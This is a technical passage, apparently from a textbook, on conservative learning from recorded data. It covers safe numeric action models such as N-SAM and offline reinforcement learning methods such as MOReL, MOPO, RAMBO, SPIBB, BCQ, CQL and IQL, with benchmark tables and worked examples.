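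| Domain | Recognised, safe | Recognised, optimistic | Solved, safe | Solved, optimistic | Invalid plan, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 79 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 3 |
| Depots | 24 | 99 | 71 | 94 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 52 | 100 | 53 | 100 | 0 |
| Farmland | 41 | 83 | 95 | 91 | 5 |
| Pogo | 36 | 93 | 81 | 24 | 76 |
| Rovers | 68 | 99 | 50 | 88 | 0 |
| Sailing | 73 | 95 | 71 | 63 | 17 |
| Satellite | 7 | 97 | 24 | 71 | 2 |
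| Sword | 22 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 7 |

The safe model permitted actions in 7% to 79% of the cases where they were applicable. That share is a poor guide to how many problems a planner can solve with the model, because the planner needs only one permitted route to the goal. In Sword, a Minecraft crafting task, the model permitted actions in 22% of applicable cases, and the planner solved 96% of the problems.

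Where the safe model did badly, the cause was often planner timeouts rather than the restriction directly. All of its failures in Driverlog, where drivers deliver packages by truck, were timeouts. In Satellite, the planner timed out on 61% of the problems and reported only 15% as unsolvable. In Rovers, however, it reported 46% as unsolvable, so the model had forbidden too much.

Pogo, the harder Minecraft task, shows the danger of the optimistic model. Almost every action that the model permitted in the evaluation data was in fact allowed, giving a precision that rounds to 100%. Yet the plans made with it failed on 76% of the problems. Random errors could not explain this, because an error rate of 0.5% per step would spoil only about 6% of twelve-step plans. The more likely explanation is model exploitation, meaning that the planner favoured shortcuts that the model wrongly permitted.

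Caution also slows learning. An agent that used only N-SAM and otherwise explored at random solved 3% of the Pogo problems during training, compared with 75% for NOAM. In Rovers and Satellite, a variant of NOAM without the safe model did slightly better than the full version. Plans from the safe model contain only actions that the agent knows will work, so it learns nothing about when actions apply by carrying them out.

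### How a strict precondition contains a wrong effect

In Sword, crafting sticks adds four to the inventory. During training, the agent always had zero sticks when it did this, so a formula that adds four and one that sets the number to four both fit the records perfectly. The regression produced the second.

As with the truck's warning light, an extra precondition made the error harmless. The safe model permits crafting only when the agent has no sticks, and in that case the learned formula and the correct one both give four. The optimistic model had the same learned formula without the precondition, so for an agent with two sticks it would predict four after crafting, when the real number is six.

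An engineer reading the safe model might see that making sticks doesn't require having none and delete the precondition, which would expose the faulty effect.

### Inventing failures to loosen the model

When real failures are impractical to collect, a learner can guess where they would occur. Watted, Mordoch and Stern tried two ways in their algorithm SAM-SVM. One inflates the hull by 1% to 30% and places imaginary failures on its surface. The other assumes that an action would have failed wherever the demonstrator chose a different action, except inside the hull. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then draws boundaries between the real successes and the imaginary failures. SAM-SVM also drops every precondition that requires a fact to be false.

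These guesses can be badly wrong, since a demonstrator may skip an action for many reasons. The paper therefore also tests a hybrid that plans with N-SAM first and uses the looser model only if N-SAM finds no plan. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after 50 training runs, with the percentage that got an invalid plan in brackets. The looser model in the table uses the second kind of guess.

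| Domain | N-SAM | Looser model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 80 (0) | 85 (0) | 87 (0) |
| Depots | 66 (0) | 94 (2) | 96 (1) |
| Driverlog | 57 (0) | 75 (0) | 72 (0) |
| Farmland | 95 (0) | 26 (73) | 96 (4) |
| Minecraft | 12 (13) | 65 (5) | 65 (5) |
| Rovers | 49 (0) | 62 (35) | 69 (28) |
| Sailing | 97 (0) | 0 (100) | 96 (4) |
| Satellite | 6 (0) | 37 (35) | 39 (33) |

The hybrid performs close to the better of its two parts in every domain. In Sailing, where every plan from the looser model failed, N-SAM solved nearly all the problems, so the hybrid rarely needed the looser model. But the hybrid has no safety guarantee of its own, and in Rovers and Satellite it produced plans that failed for about three problems in ten. An agent could limit the damage by tracking which model produced each plan and asking for approval before carrying out one from the looser model.

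In Rovers, the variant that inflates the hull by 1% solved 81% of the problems with no invalid plans, compared with 49% for N-SAM. Some of the gain probably came from dropping the negative preconditions, which had also limited SAM in the version of Rovers without numbers.

The results also explain the timeouts. The planner has to check an inequality for every flat side of a hull, and a hull in several dimensions can have very many sides. N-SAM learned an average of 3,307 numeric preconditions in Satellite, where the true model has two. In Driverlog, it learned 180, while the true model has none. More data did not help there, as N-SAM solved 60% of the Driverlog problems after 20 runs and 57% after 50.

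PlanMiner, an older learner without a safety guarantee, looks for simple comparisons between quantities instead. It solved 91% of the Satellite problems and all of the Driverlog problems, with no invalid plans in either domain. But all of its plans for Sailing failed, and it produced invalid plans for 73% of the Farmland problems. Simple rules are likely to work only in domains with few numeric preconditions.

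### When rounding breaks the guarantee

N-SAM's plans should never fail, but it produced invalid plans for 13% of the Minecraft problems and solved 12%. Watted and colleagues attribute the failures to rounding. Planners treat a numeric condition as met if it is off by less than some tolerance, which was 0.1 in these tests, and small errors accumulated over a plan. The failed plans also violated the learned model, so the model had not wrongly permitted them. An agent could catch such plans by checking them against the learned model before acting.

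The original N-SAM experiments produced no invalid plans, but *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* discusses when rounding would undermine the proof. If each step's prediction can be off by up to ε, plans of at most ℓ steps stay applicable as long as every recorded use of an action lay at least ℓ·ε inside the true boundary. For an error of 0.001 and 50 steps, that margin is 0.05. The agent can't confirm that it has this margin because it doesn't know the true boundary. Even with the margin, no plan is guaranteed to reach a goal that requires an exact numeric value.

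### Safe models against reinforcement learning in Minecraft

Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning*, compared N-SAM with methods that learn a policy directly. The tasks were crafting a wooden sword and crafting a pogo stick. Both require planning ahead because crafting is irreversible and wood is limited. For example, an agent that turns all its planks into sticks can no longer make a pogo stick.

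In the first comparison, every method learned from successful runs by an expert program. The reinforcement learning algorithms DQN and QR-DQN and the imitation method GAIL never solved either task. Behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to copy the expert's choice in each state, was the only serious competitor to N-SAM. It learned the sword task faster, solving more than 80% of the problems after 40 runs, when N-SAM had not yet reached that level.

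On longer tasks, N-SAM was far ahead. On the largest maps, it solved 91% of the pogo problems that took at least 12 steps, while behavioural cloning solved 13%. A model learned on 6 × 6 maps also worked nearly as well on 15 × 15 maps as one learned on 15 × 15 maps, because its actions refer to parameters instead of particular map squares. However, the planner had up to an hour per problem on the largest pogo maps. The comparison also left out the pessimistic algorithms designed for fixed datasets, so it is weak evidence of how N-SAM compares with the best offline reinforcement learning methods.

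These success rates are much higher than the 12% that Watted and colleagues report for N-SAM in Minecraft. Here N-SAM learned from up to 800 pogo runs instead of 50, and the two papers describe the game's states differently.

In the second comparison, agents chose their own actions. Benyamin and colleagues combined N-SAM with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in a system called RAMP. RAMP carries out a plan from the safe model if the planner finds one, and otherwise lets PPO choose the actions. RAMP adds PPO's successful runs to N-SAM's records. It also trains PPO on the planner's solutions and on shortened versions of PPO's own runs, in which RAMP has replaced two steps with a single action that leads to the same state according to the safe model. RAMP does not have to test these shortcuts in the game, because the safe model's predictions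 are exact.

After training on 50 pogo problems on the largest maps, RAMP had solved 84% of them and PPO alone 68%. A version without the planner, which used the safe model only to find shortcuts, solved 82%. A version with neither the planner nor the safe model, which only removed loops from PPO's runs, solved 56%. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from using the safe model to improve the training data, while planning with it added only two percentage points.

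## World models that treat unfamiliar transitions as failure

The movements of a walking robot don't follow linear formulas, so N-SAM's guarantees don't apply to them. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses neural networks, which produce a prediction for any state and action, even unfamiliar ones. To make such a model conservative, designers have it predict failure or a lower reward where there is little data. An agent trained inside the model then learns to avoid those states and actions.

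Most of these methods train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from the same dataset but start from different random settings. The networks learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where data are scarce, so the methods use the amount of disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

### Sending the agent to a dead end

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use this disagreement to divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown. Their algorithm has five steps:

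1. Train an ensemble to predict the next state. The experiments used four networks.
2. For any state-action pair, compute the largest distance between two networks' predictions, disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.
3. Flag the pair as unknown if this distance exceeds a threshold.
4. Add a state called HALT to the model. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, no action leads out of it, and every step spent there costs a penalty κ.
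5. Train a policy in the modified model with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

HALT is the reverse of the fictitious state in R-max: it drives the agent away from unknown pairs instead of attracting it to them.

The theory behind MOReL uses a stricter definition of "known". A pair counts as known only if the predicted probabilities are guaranteed to lie within α of the true ones (in total variation distance). Rewards lie between −R and R, and HALT pays −R, the worst possible. If the model also has the right starting states, then every policy π satisfies

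J_model(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γRα / (1 − γ)²

The model is nearly right about known pairs and predicts the worst outcome for all others. Only the small errors on known pairs can therefore make a policy score higher in the model than in reality. The policy's score in the model minus the last term is a lower bound on its real performance. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the last term is 19.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. With α = 0.01 it is 198, which makes the bound almost useless.

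A cautious agent earns less reward when the best policy needs an unknown action. With unlimited data, the loss is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the step at which the best policy first takes such an action. In the same example, the loss is at most 1.3 if T is 500 and at most 73 if T is 100.

The bound does not apply to the practical algorithm, because the networks' error can exceed their disagreement. Still, in tests on four simulated robots, the score in the model never substantially exceeded the real one. Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies without the HALT state. These did about as well as earlier methods at first, but on three of the robots their performance could fall sharply after a few hundred updates, which suggests model exploitation.

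### Subtracting a penalty instead

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, leave the predicted transitions alone and lower the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets its weight. At each step, the model may predict a next state that is worth more than the real one, and the discounted sum of these gaps is exactly the difference between a policy's return in the model and its real return. If u is never smaller than the model's error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward, the penalty removes at least as much return as the model could have added, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return.

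It follows that the policy MOPO finds, π̂, satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

for every policy π, where U(π) is the discounted total uncertainty that π meets in the model. The behaviour policy meets little, since the model learned from its data, so MOPO should at least come close to matching it.

With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory sets λ to 99. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any network predicts for its own output, and they acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee. The choice is odd because a predicted standard deviation mainly reflects randomness in the environment, not epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement, which fits some later versions better than the original. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline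 Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, penalises epistemic uncertainty to train policies for real robots.

The penalty is meant to allow some departures from the data. In one test, the dataset recorded a simulated two-legged "cheetah" running, and the new reward was for jumping while running. MOPO's policy scored 4,017, more than twice the score of the best episode in the dataset (1,809). The same algorithm without a penalty scored 2,971, and the best method that kept its policy close to the behaviour policy scored 1,070.

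### A known route and an unseen shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot can take a recorded route with a predicted return of 10 and a disagreement of 0.2, or an unrecorded shortcut with a predicted return of 20 and a disagreement of 3. A soft penalty subtracts λ times the disagreement from the return, so the route scores 10 − 0.2λ and the shortcut scores 20 − 3λ. The scores are equal when λ is about 3.57. The robot takes the shortcut when λ = 3 (11 against 9.4) and the recorded route when λ = 5 (9 against 5).

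A hard cut with a threshold of 1 sends the shortcut to HALT, so its predicted return doesn't affect the choice. If the model were badly wrong and predicted 200 for the shortcut, the hard cut would still reject it, but the soft penalty would do so only with λ above 68. The most exaggerated predictions are therefore the most likely to outweigh a fixed penalty. The λ from the theory prevents this because it makes the penalty as large as the whole range of possible future rewards wherever a prediction could be completely wrong, but a tuned λ does not guarantee this.

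The hard cut is also cruder than a soft penalty. It ends the episode at a disagreement of 1.01 but doesn't penalize the robot at all at 0.99. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which HALT makes impossible.

Both rules can penalise uncertainty that has no consequences. If the networks' predictions differ on whether a robot will land slightly to the left or right, but it can walk on equally well from either spot, there is no reason to avoid the action. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) draws N plausible versions of the transition at each step and continues with the one that has the k-th lowest value, instead of penalising uncertainty directly. With N = 10 and k = 2, this concentrates on outcomes around the 11th percentile. If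 all the versions lead to equally good futures, the action's estimated value is not reduced. The method clearly outperformed earlier ones on 9 of 18 benchmark datasets, without separate tuning for each.

Penalties also limit what the agent practises inside the model. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy task in which the data cover only a diagonal strip and the high rewards lie beyond it. MOPO's policy never reached them. The paper's method trains a second policy with a bonus for uncertainty, uses it to collect imagined experience outside the strip, and then applies the usual penalties to that experience before training the final policy. This method reached the rewards, and on standard benchmarks it improved on its penalised baseline by about 30%. The gain was uneven, and on data from a hopping robot moving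 at random, it scored 9 while MOPO scored 32. Success in the toy task also depends on the model being accurate outside the strip, which nobody could have checked from the data.

### Training the model against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid measuring uncertainty altogether. Their algorithm, RAMBO, alternates between improving the policy and making the model worse for it. The model minimises

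λV(π) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions)

where V(π) is the policy's value in the model. The second term rewards the model for fitting the data. With a small λ, such as 0.0003, that term dominates wherever there are records. Elsewhere only the first term has any force, so the predictions there become gloomier. For the warehouse robot, an adversarial model would be free to predict a fall at 6 metres per second.

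In theory, the worst model that still fits the data closely enough gives a lower bound on a policy's real value, provided the true environment also fits that closely. RAMBO only approximates this worst case.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. Random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Across twelve walking, running and hopping datasets, RAMBO averaged 69, compared with 58 without the adversarial training. Yet on some datasets it did best with λ set to zero. RAMBO did badly in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. It averaged 11 on the six mazes, while MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all of them. The best method without a world model averaged 63. One suggested explanation is that policies trained in a world model are too aggressive and run into walls.

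### When every network makes the same mistake

The models in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. If an engineer fits ten straight lines to the warehouse robot's log, all ten predict 60 parcels an hour at 6 metres per second, so their disagreement is zero even though the robot tips over at that speed. Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, but networks with the same design and data can also share errors.

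In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well several uncertainty estimates track a model's real errors. They first tested models on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. For the running robot, MOReL's measure had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true error (1 would mean identical rankings).

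In a harder test, they trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' imagined steps in the real simulator. The correlation fell to 0.58 for the running robot but barely changed for the hopping robot (0.77 to 0.75). So on one of the two robots, the warning signal was much weaker on the kind of data that model exploitation produces. The measure was also poor at identifying the worst 1% of errors, with an average precision (roughly the share of alarms that are genuine) of 0.26.

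The same study found that these measures track the model's error better than distance from the data. An ensemble's uncertainty can be low for a state far from any in the data, and its prediction there is sometimes right. MOReL and MOPO therefore try to confine an agent to actions whose effects the networks can predict. This is a looser restriction than allowing only actions whose effects were observed, and it explains how MOPO could learn to jump from recordings of running.

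MOPO's measure of uncertainty did worse in a simple check by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *VIPO*. They chose 1,000 transitions of a walking robot, found about 50,000 transitions at or near these points, and deleted a growing share of those 50,000 before training. Uncertainty at the chosen points should have risen as the data was removed, but MOPO's measure hardly changed.

### Newer tests of what the model knows

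VIPO adds a second check on the model during training. It estimates the value of the behaviour policy twice, once from the recorded rewards and once from outcomes the model generates. The two estimates should agree if the model is accurate and there is enough data, so VIPO adds their squared difference to the model's training loss. When Chen and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment with models trained this way, the uncertainty rose steadily.

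The average prediction error on held-out data also fell by 30%, from 0.173 to 0.121. More than half of that improvement came from one of the twelve datasets. The held-out data came from the same recordings as the training data, so the figure does not measure accuracy on unfamiliar actions. VIPO supplies a better model to an existing method, such as MOPO or MOBILE, and keeps that method's penalty. MOBILE, a 2023 method, penalises disagreement about the value of the next state instead of about the state itself.

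Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ensemble disagreement is a valid guide only near the data, so a method needs another way to detect when it has left the data. Their model, MC-ETM, assigns an "energy" to each combination of state, action and next state, low for plausible combinations and high for implausible ones. To sharpen the boundary between the two, they first train a network to compress recorded next states into a few numbers. These numbers describe the *manifold*, the thin region of possible states where real ones lie. Changing the numbers slightly produces next states that are close to the real outcomes but wrong, and the energy model learns to tell the two apart.

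During policy training, MC-ETM combines the hard cut with the soft penalty. If even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold, the imagined run stops and earns nothing more. Below the threshold, the method subtracts a penalty for disagreement about value. The method's bound has a separate term for each case and requires the disagreement to be reliable only below the threshold. Stopping with no further reward deters the agent only if continuing would normally earn a positive reward. In a task where every step earns a negative reward, the agent would benefit from stopping early, which is why MOReL's theory assigns HALT the worst possible reward.

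The table gives average scores on the same twelve types of D4RL dataset, as reported in the two 2026 papers.

| Method | Where the model is doubtful | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL (2020) | The episode ends with a penalty | 64.4 |
| RAMBO (2022) | The model predicts worse outcomes | 67.7 |
| MOPO (2020, retrained) | The reward is lower | 70.3 |
| MOBILE (2023) | The value estimate is lower | 80.0 |
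| MC-ETM (2026) | The run stops, or the value estimate is lower | 80.8 |
| VIPO with MOBILE (2026) | As in MOBILE, with a better model | 83.6 |

MC-ETM's lead over MOBILE is less than one point, about as large as the variation between training runs. VIPO's gain is larger on NeoRL, another robot benchmark, where it raised MOBILE's average from 60.7 to 73.3. MOBILE scored zero on six AntMaze tasks. LEQ, a 2024 method, averaged 61.0 on them, and VIPO raised this to 64.9, although the score on one of the largest mazes fell from 56 to 27.

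### How much depends on the settings

Differences of a few points are hard to interpret because the same algorithm can score very differently depending on who runs it. In the comparison by Rigter and colleagues, MOPO averaged 34 on these datasets. Another group retrained it on the same version of the data and got the 70.3 shown in the table.

In the original MOPO results, MOPO scored 24 on a hopping dataset in which half the data came from an expert, while a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also criticizes MOPO for often failing to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it. Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's score on that hopping dataset to 106 by using a penalty coefficient of 39 and imagined runs of 43 steps. The usual search had covered only the values 1 and 5 for each setting.

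These imagined runs are called *rollouts*. In most of these methods, a rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and errors can compound. Lu and colleagues found that errors often appear as spikes rather than building up steadily, and that a rollout can return to realistic states after a spike. Longer rollouts contained more spikes, but they typically improved performance when the penalty was large enough.

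The best rollout length ranged from 5 to 47 steps across datasets, and the best penalty coefficient from 0.2 to 39. The best measure of uncertainty varied too, though the standard deviation or variance of the whole ensemble was best most often. Measures based on a maximum, like those of MOReL and MOPO, tend to grow as networks are added to the ensemble, so a threshold chosen for four networks may be wrong for ten. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised MOPO's average score from 34 to 65, while a single setting for all datasets reached 49.

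Such tuning usually relies on testing policies in the real environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid. Rigter and colleagues call limited tuning of this kind the most common practice in the field. When they chose RAMBO's settings from the training data alone, its average score fell only from 69 to 65, but they had just three combinations to choose from.

### Why a perfect model can still fail

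Errors in the world model are not the only problem, because training can fail even with a perfect model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. Uncertainty was then zero, so there were no penalties. The score fell from 113 to 6 on the hopping dataset with expert data, and to below 8 on all three walking datasets tested. Only the running robot kept most of its performance.

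The cause is the truncation of rollouts. Suppose a robot moves along a row of rooms, all the recorded states are in room 0, and each rollout lasts three steps. The robot can reach room 3 only on the last step, so no step ever starts there. The algorithm corrects a state's value estimate only if a step starts in that state, so the estimate for room 3 keeps its random initial value. Each estimate also includes the discounted estimate for the next state, so the error spreads to the other rooms. If the estimate for room 3 is 50 and no room contains any reward, then with γ = 0.99 the algorithm learns that heading for room 3 is worth 49.5 from room 2, 49.0 from room 1 and 48.5 from room 0. The policy therefore heads for room 3 every time, but it never acts there, so the algorithm never corrects the error.

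Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*. In a similar toy task with a perfect model, value estimates grew without limit and the policy ignored the rewards. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the problem. On D4RL, the value estimates also exploded, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true rewards. Model exploitation could explain the explosion only if the imagined rewards were around 100 million.

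The edge-of-reach problem is the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues described, but it occurs at states at the end of a rollout instead of at unfamiliar actions. It also suggests a different reason why the penalties in MOPO and its successors work. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty tends to be higher, so a penalty on uncertainty happens to keep the agent away from them. This protection disappears as world models improve.

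Sims and colleagues propose RAVL, which drops the uncertainty penalty. It trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate for each next state. The estimates vary most for states the value functions were never trained on, so the lowest estimate is especially low there. On the hopping dataset with expert data, RAVL scored 110 with the learned model and 107 with the perfect one. With learned models, it averaged 77 over the twelve datasets, slightly below MOBILE's average.

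RAVL does not protect an agent from an inaccurate model. The learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, so edge-of-reach states cause most of the problems there. When the model is also inaccurate, Sims and colleagues suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty, but how to balance the two is an open question.

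## Policies and value estimates restricted to recorded actions

Other offline methods learn without a world model. They train a value function, Q(s, a), and stay within the data by restricting either the policy or the value estimates.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

The standard training rule is the *Bellman update*. For each recorded transition, it moves the estimate towards the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action:

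Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The dataset contains the reward r and the next state s′, but the maximum is taken over every action a′, including those never tried in s′.

Suppose a cart moves from A to B to C, and the recorded action at C delivers a parcel worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the correct estimates are 10 at C, 9 at B and 8.1 at A. If the network estimates 100 for an untried action at C that is really worth nothing, the update gives 90 at B and 81 at A. These estimates are ten times too high, even though the moves from A and B are both in the records.

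The error can also compound, because one network produces all the estimates and raising one tends to raise others. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step and stays in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value is 10. If the network's estimate for some untried action is always 5% above its estimate for the recorded one, the update becomes Q ← 1 + 0.9 × 1.05 × Q, which settles at 18.2. If it is always 20% above, the multiplier is 1.08 and the estimate grows without limit.

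In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a running robot. The algorithm's value estimates became enormous while its actual returns were negative, and larger datasets of the same kind did not fix this. An unrestricted algorithm often did well on recordings of random behaviour, where every action is equally likely to appear.

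### A rare action that happens to be the best

Suppose a dispatcher has sent 90% of trucks by the main road, 9% over a bridge and 1% through a tunnel. A trip is worth 10 by the main road, 12 by the bridge and 20 by the tunnel, so the average trip is worth 10.28. The next table gives the average value of a trip under four possible rules, assuming the value estimates are accurate.

| Rule for the new policy | 100 recorded trips | 1,000 trips | 10,000 trips |
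|---|---|---|---|
| Shift at most 10 percentage points of probability | 11.28 | 11.28 | 11.28 |
| Use any road with a share above 0.5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Use any road with a share above 2% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Choose freely only among roads with at least 20 records | 10.28 | 12.08 | 20 |

The first rule keeps each road's share of trucks close to its recorded share. It can raise the tunnel's share from 1% to 11%, but 80% of trucks must still take the main road. The second and third rules match only the support of the data, so they allow unlimited use of any road above the cut-off, even if the dispatcher rarely used it. With a cut-off of 0.5%, they send every truck through the tunnel.

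With 100 recorded trips, though, that decision rests on a single trip through the tunnel, which may have been lucky. The count threshold is the only one of these rules that accounts for the amount of evidence. With 1,000 trips, the tunnel has only ten records, so it keeps its old share of 1% and the other 99% of trucks take the bridge. With 10,000 trips, all the roads meet the threshold.

### Copying the old policy where records are few

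Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, built the count threshold into an algorithm called SPIBB. It needs to know the old policy π_b. Where N(s, a) is the number of records of a state-action pair and N_min the threshold, the new policy satisfies

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) if N(s, a) < N_min

and gives all the remaining probability to the best-rated action that meets the threshold. The Bellman update uses the same split. If the tunnel is below the threshold and the network wrongly rates it at 100, the error therefore enters earlier estimates with a weight of only 1%.

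The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N_min) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − (predicted improvement)

where V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On the paper's grid of 25 squares with four actions, returns are at most 1 and γ is 0.95. With δ = 5% and a threshold of 10, the first term is about 181, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records per pair.

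Small thresholds worked in practice. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets for each setting and examined both the average and the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the records contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst policies were generally no worse than the old one, except with low thresholds and very small datasets. A variant that can also reduce the probability of rarely recorded actions has no guarantee, but it usually performed better and was safer.

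SPIBB's caution was a disadvantage when the old policy was bad. On randomly generated problems with a nearly random old policy, ordinary reinforcement learning beat SPIBB on small datasets because almost any change was an improvement.

For a simulated helicopter with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby records of the same action instead of exact matches, and gave more distant records less weight. A threshold of 1 on this weighted count improved the average result, but improving the worst 10% of results required a threshold of at least 8.

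### Choosing among actions that resemble the data

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as their remedy for extrapolation error, trains a generative model G to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, the model proposes n candidates, a second network may adjust each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ

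The method is plain imitation with one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. In the road example, the tunnel is among ten candidates 9.6% of the time and among a hundred 63% of the time. The number of candidates therefore determines how rare an action can be before the agent effectively loses access to it.

BCQ was the only method in the original tests to match or beat the behaviour policy on every task. It clearly outperformed even an expert whose actions were replaced with random ones 30% of the time and had noise added otherwise. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found that when a single behaviour policy generated the data, the offline methods of the time failed to beat that policy.

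Kumar, Fu and colleagues argue that BCQ stays too close to the recorded frequencies. A policy that matches an almost random behaviour policy will also act almost at random, even when the data are good enough to learn from. Their method, BEAR, is based on a support rule, which lets a policy take any action whose probability under the behaviour policy is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold admits more good actions but makes the value estimates less reliable.

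The behaviour policy's probabilities are usually unknown, so the practical version of BEAR compares samples. It maximises the lowest of several value estimates, subject to a limit of 0.05 on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between recorded actions x and the policy's actions y:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

Here k measures how similar two actions are. With only four or five samples, MMD depends more on the range of the actions than on their exact frequencies. This sample size also worked best.

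This only roughly approximates the support rule. Five samples of the dispatcher's choices would include a tunnel trip only 5% of the time. When they don't, always taking the tunnel would violate the limit in that state if k treats the three roads as dissimilar, even though the theoretical rule could permit it.

On data from a half-trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, which often scored about the same as imitation. BEAR also learned from a random policy's data, where BCQ failed. Replacing MMD with a measure that compares frequencies worsened the results on the half-trained policy's data. But Kumar and colleagues report that BEAR's performance still sometimes declined over long training runs.

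### Lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the value function instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

α · ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ) + ½ · (Bellman error)²

Training lowers the value estimates for actions that the policy favours and raises them for recorded actions. These effects cancel where the policy matches the recorded behaviour. A common version replaces the average estimate over the policy's actions with log Σ exp Q(s, a), which depends mostly on the highest estimates.

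For a single decision with accurate data, the penalty lowers the predicted value of a policy π by

α · ( Σ π(a | s)² / π_b(a | s) − 1 )

CQL's penalty is 0.11α for always taking the main road, 10.1α for the bridge and 99α for the tunnel. With α = 0.1, the predicted values are 10.0, 11.0 and 10.1, so the bridge has the highest value. With α = 0.05, the tunnel has the highest value by a wide margin, at 15.05. CQL thus penalises departures from the recorded frequencies, even when every action is within the support.

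This can hurt performance when the data are mixed. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in some state, and someone adds nine random records for each of the expert's. The action's share falls from 100% to just over 10%, and the penalty for always taking it rises from zero to nearly 9α. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell on two robots as the proportion of random data increased.

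If α is large enough, the policy's predicted value is a lower bound on its real value. The required α is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times the data halves it. The bound applies to the policy's overall value, but estimates for individual actions can still be too high. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so it doesn't cover actions that the behaviour policy would never take.

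### Learning without evaluating unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) removes the maximum that causes the trouble. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second function V(s) on the values of recorded actions only, with a lopsided squared error:

loss for V = average of w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) > V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise

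The update for Q then becomes Q(s, a) ← r + γV(s′), which involves no unseen action. V is the average value of the recorded actions when τ = 0.5, and approaches the value of the best one as τ approaches 1. In the road example, V is 10.3 at τ = 0.5, 11.4 at 0.9, 15.1 at 0.99 and 19.1 at 0.999. A rare action therefore has little effect on V unless τ is very close to 1.

A single function would be simpler, but it would overrate actions that occasionally have lucky outcomes. If an action earns a reward of 100 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, a lopsided average over those outcomes would put its value above the true average of 1. IQL avoids this by using an ordinary average over chance outcomes when it trains Q and applying the lopsided error only to differences between actions.

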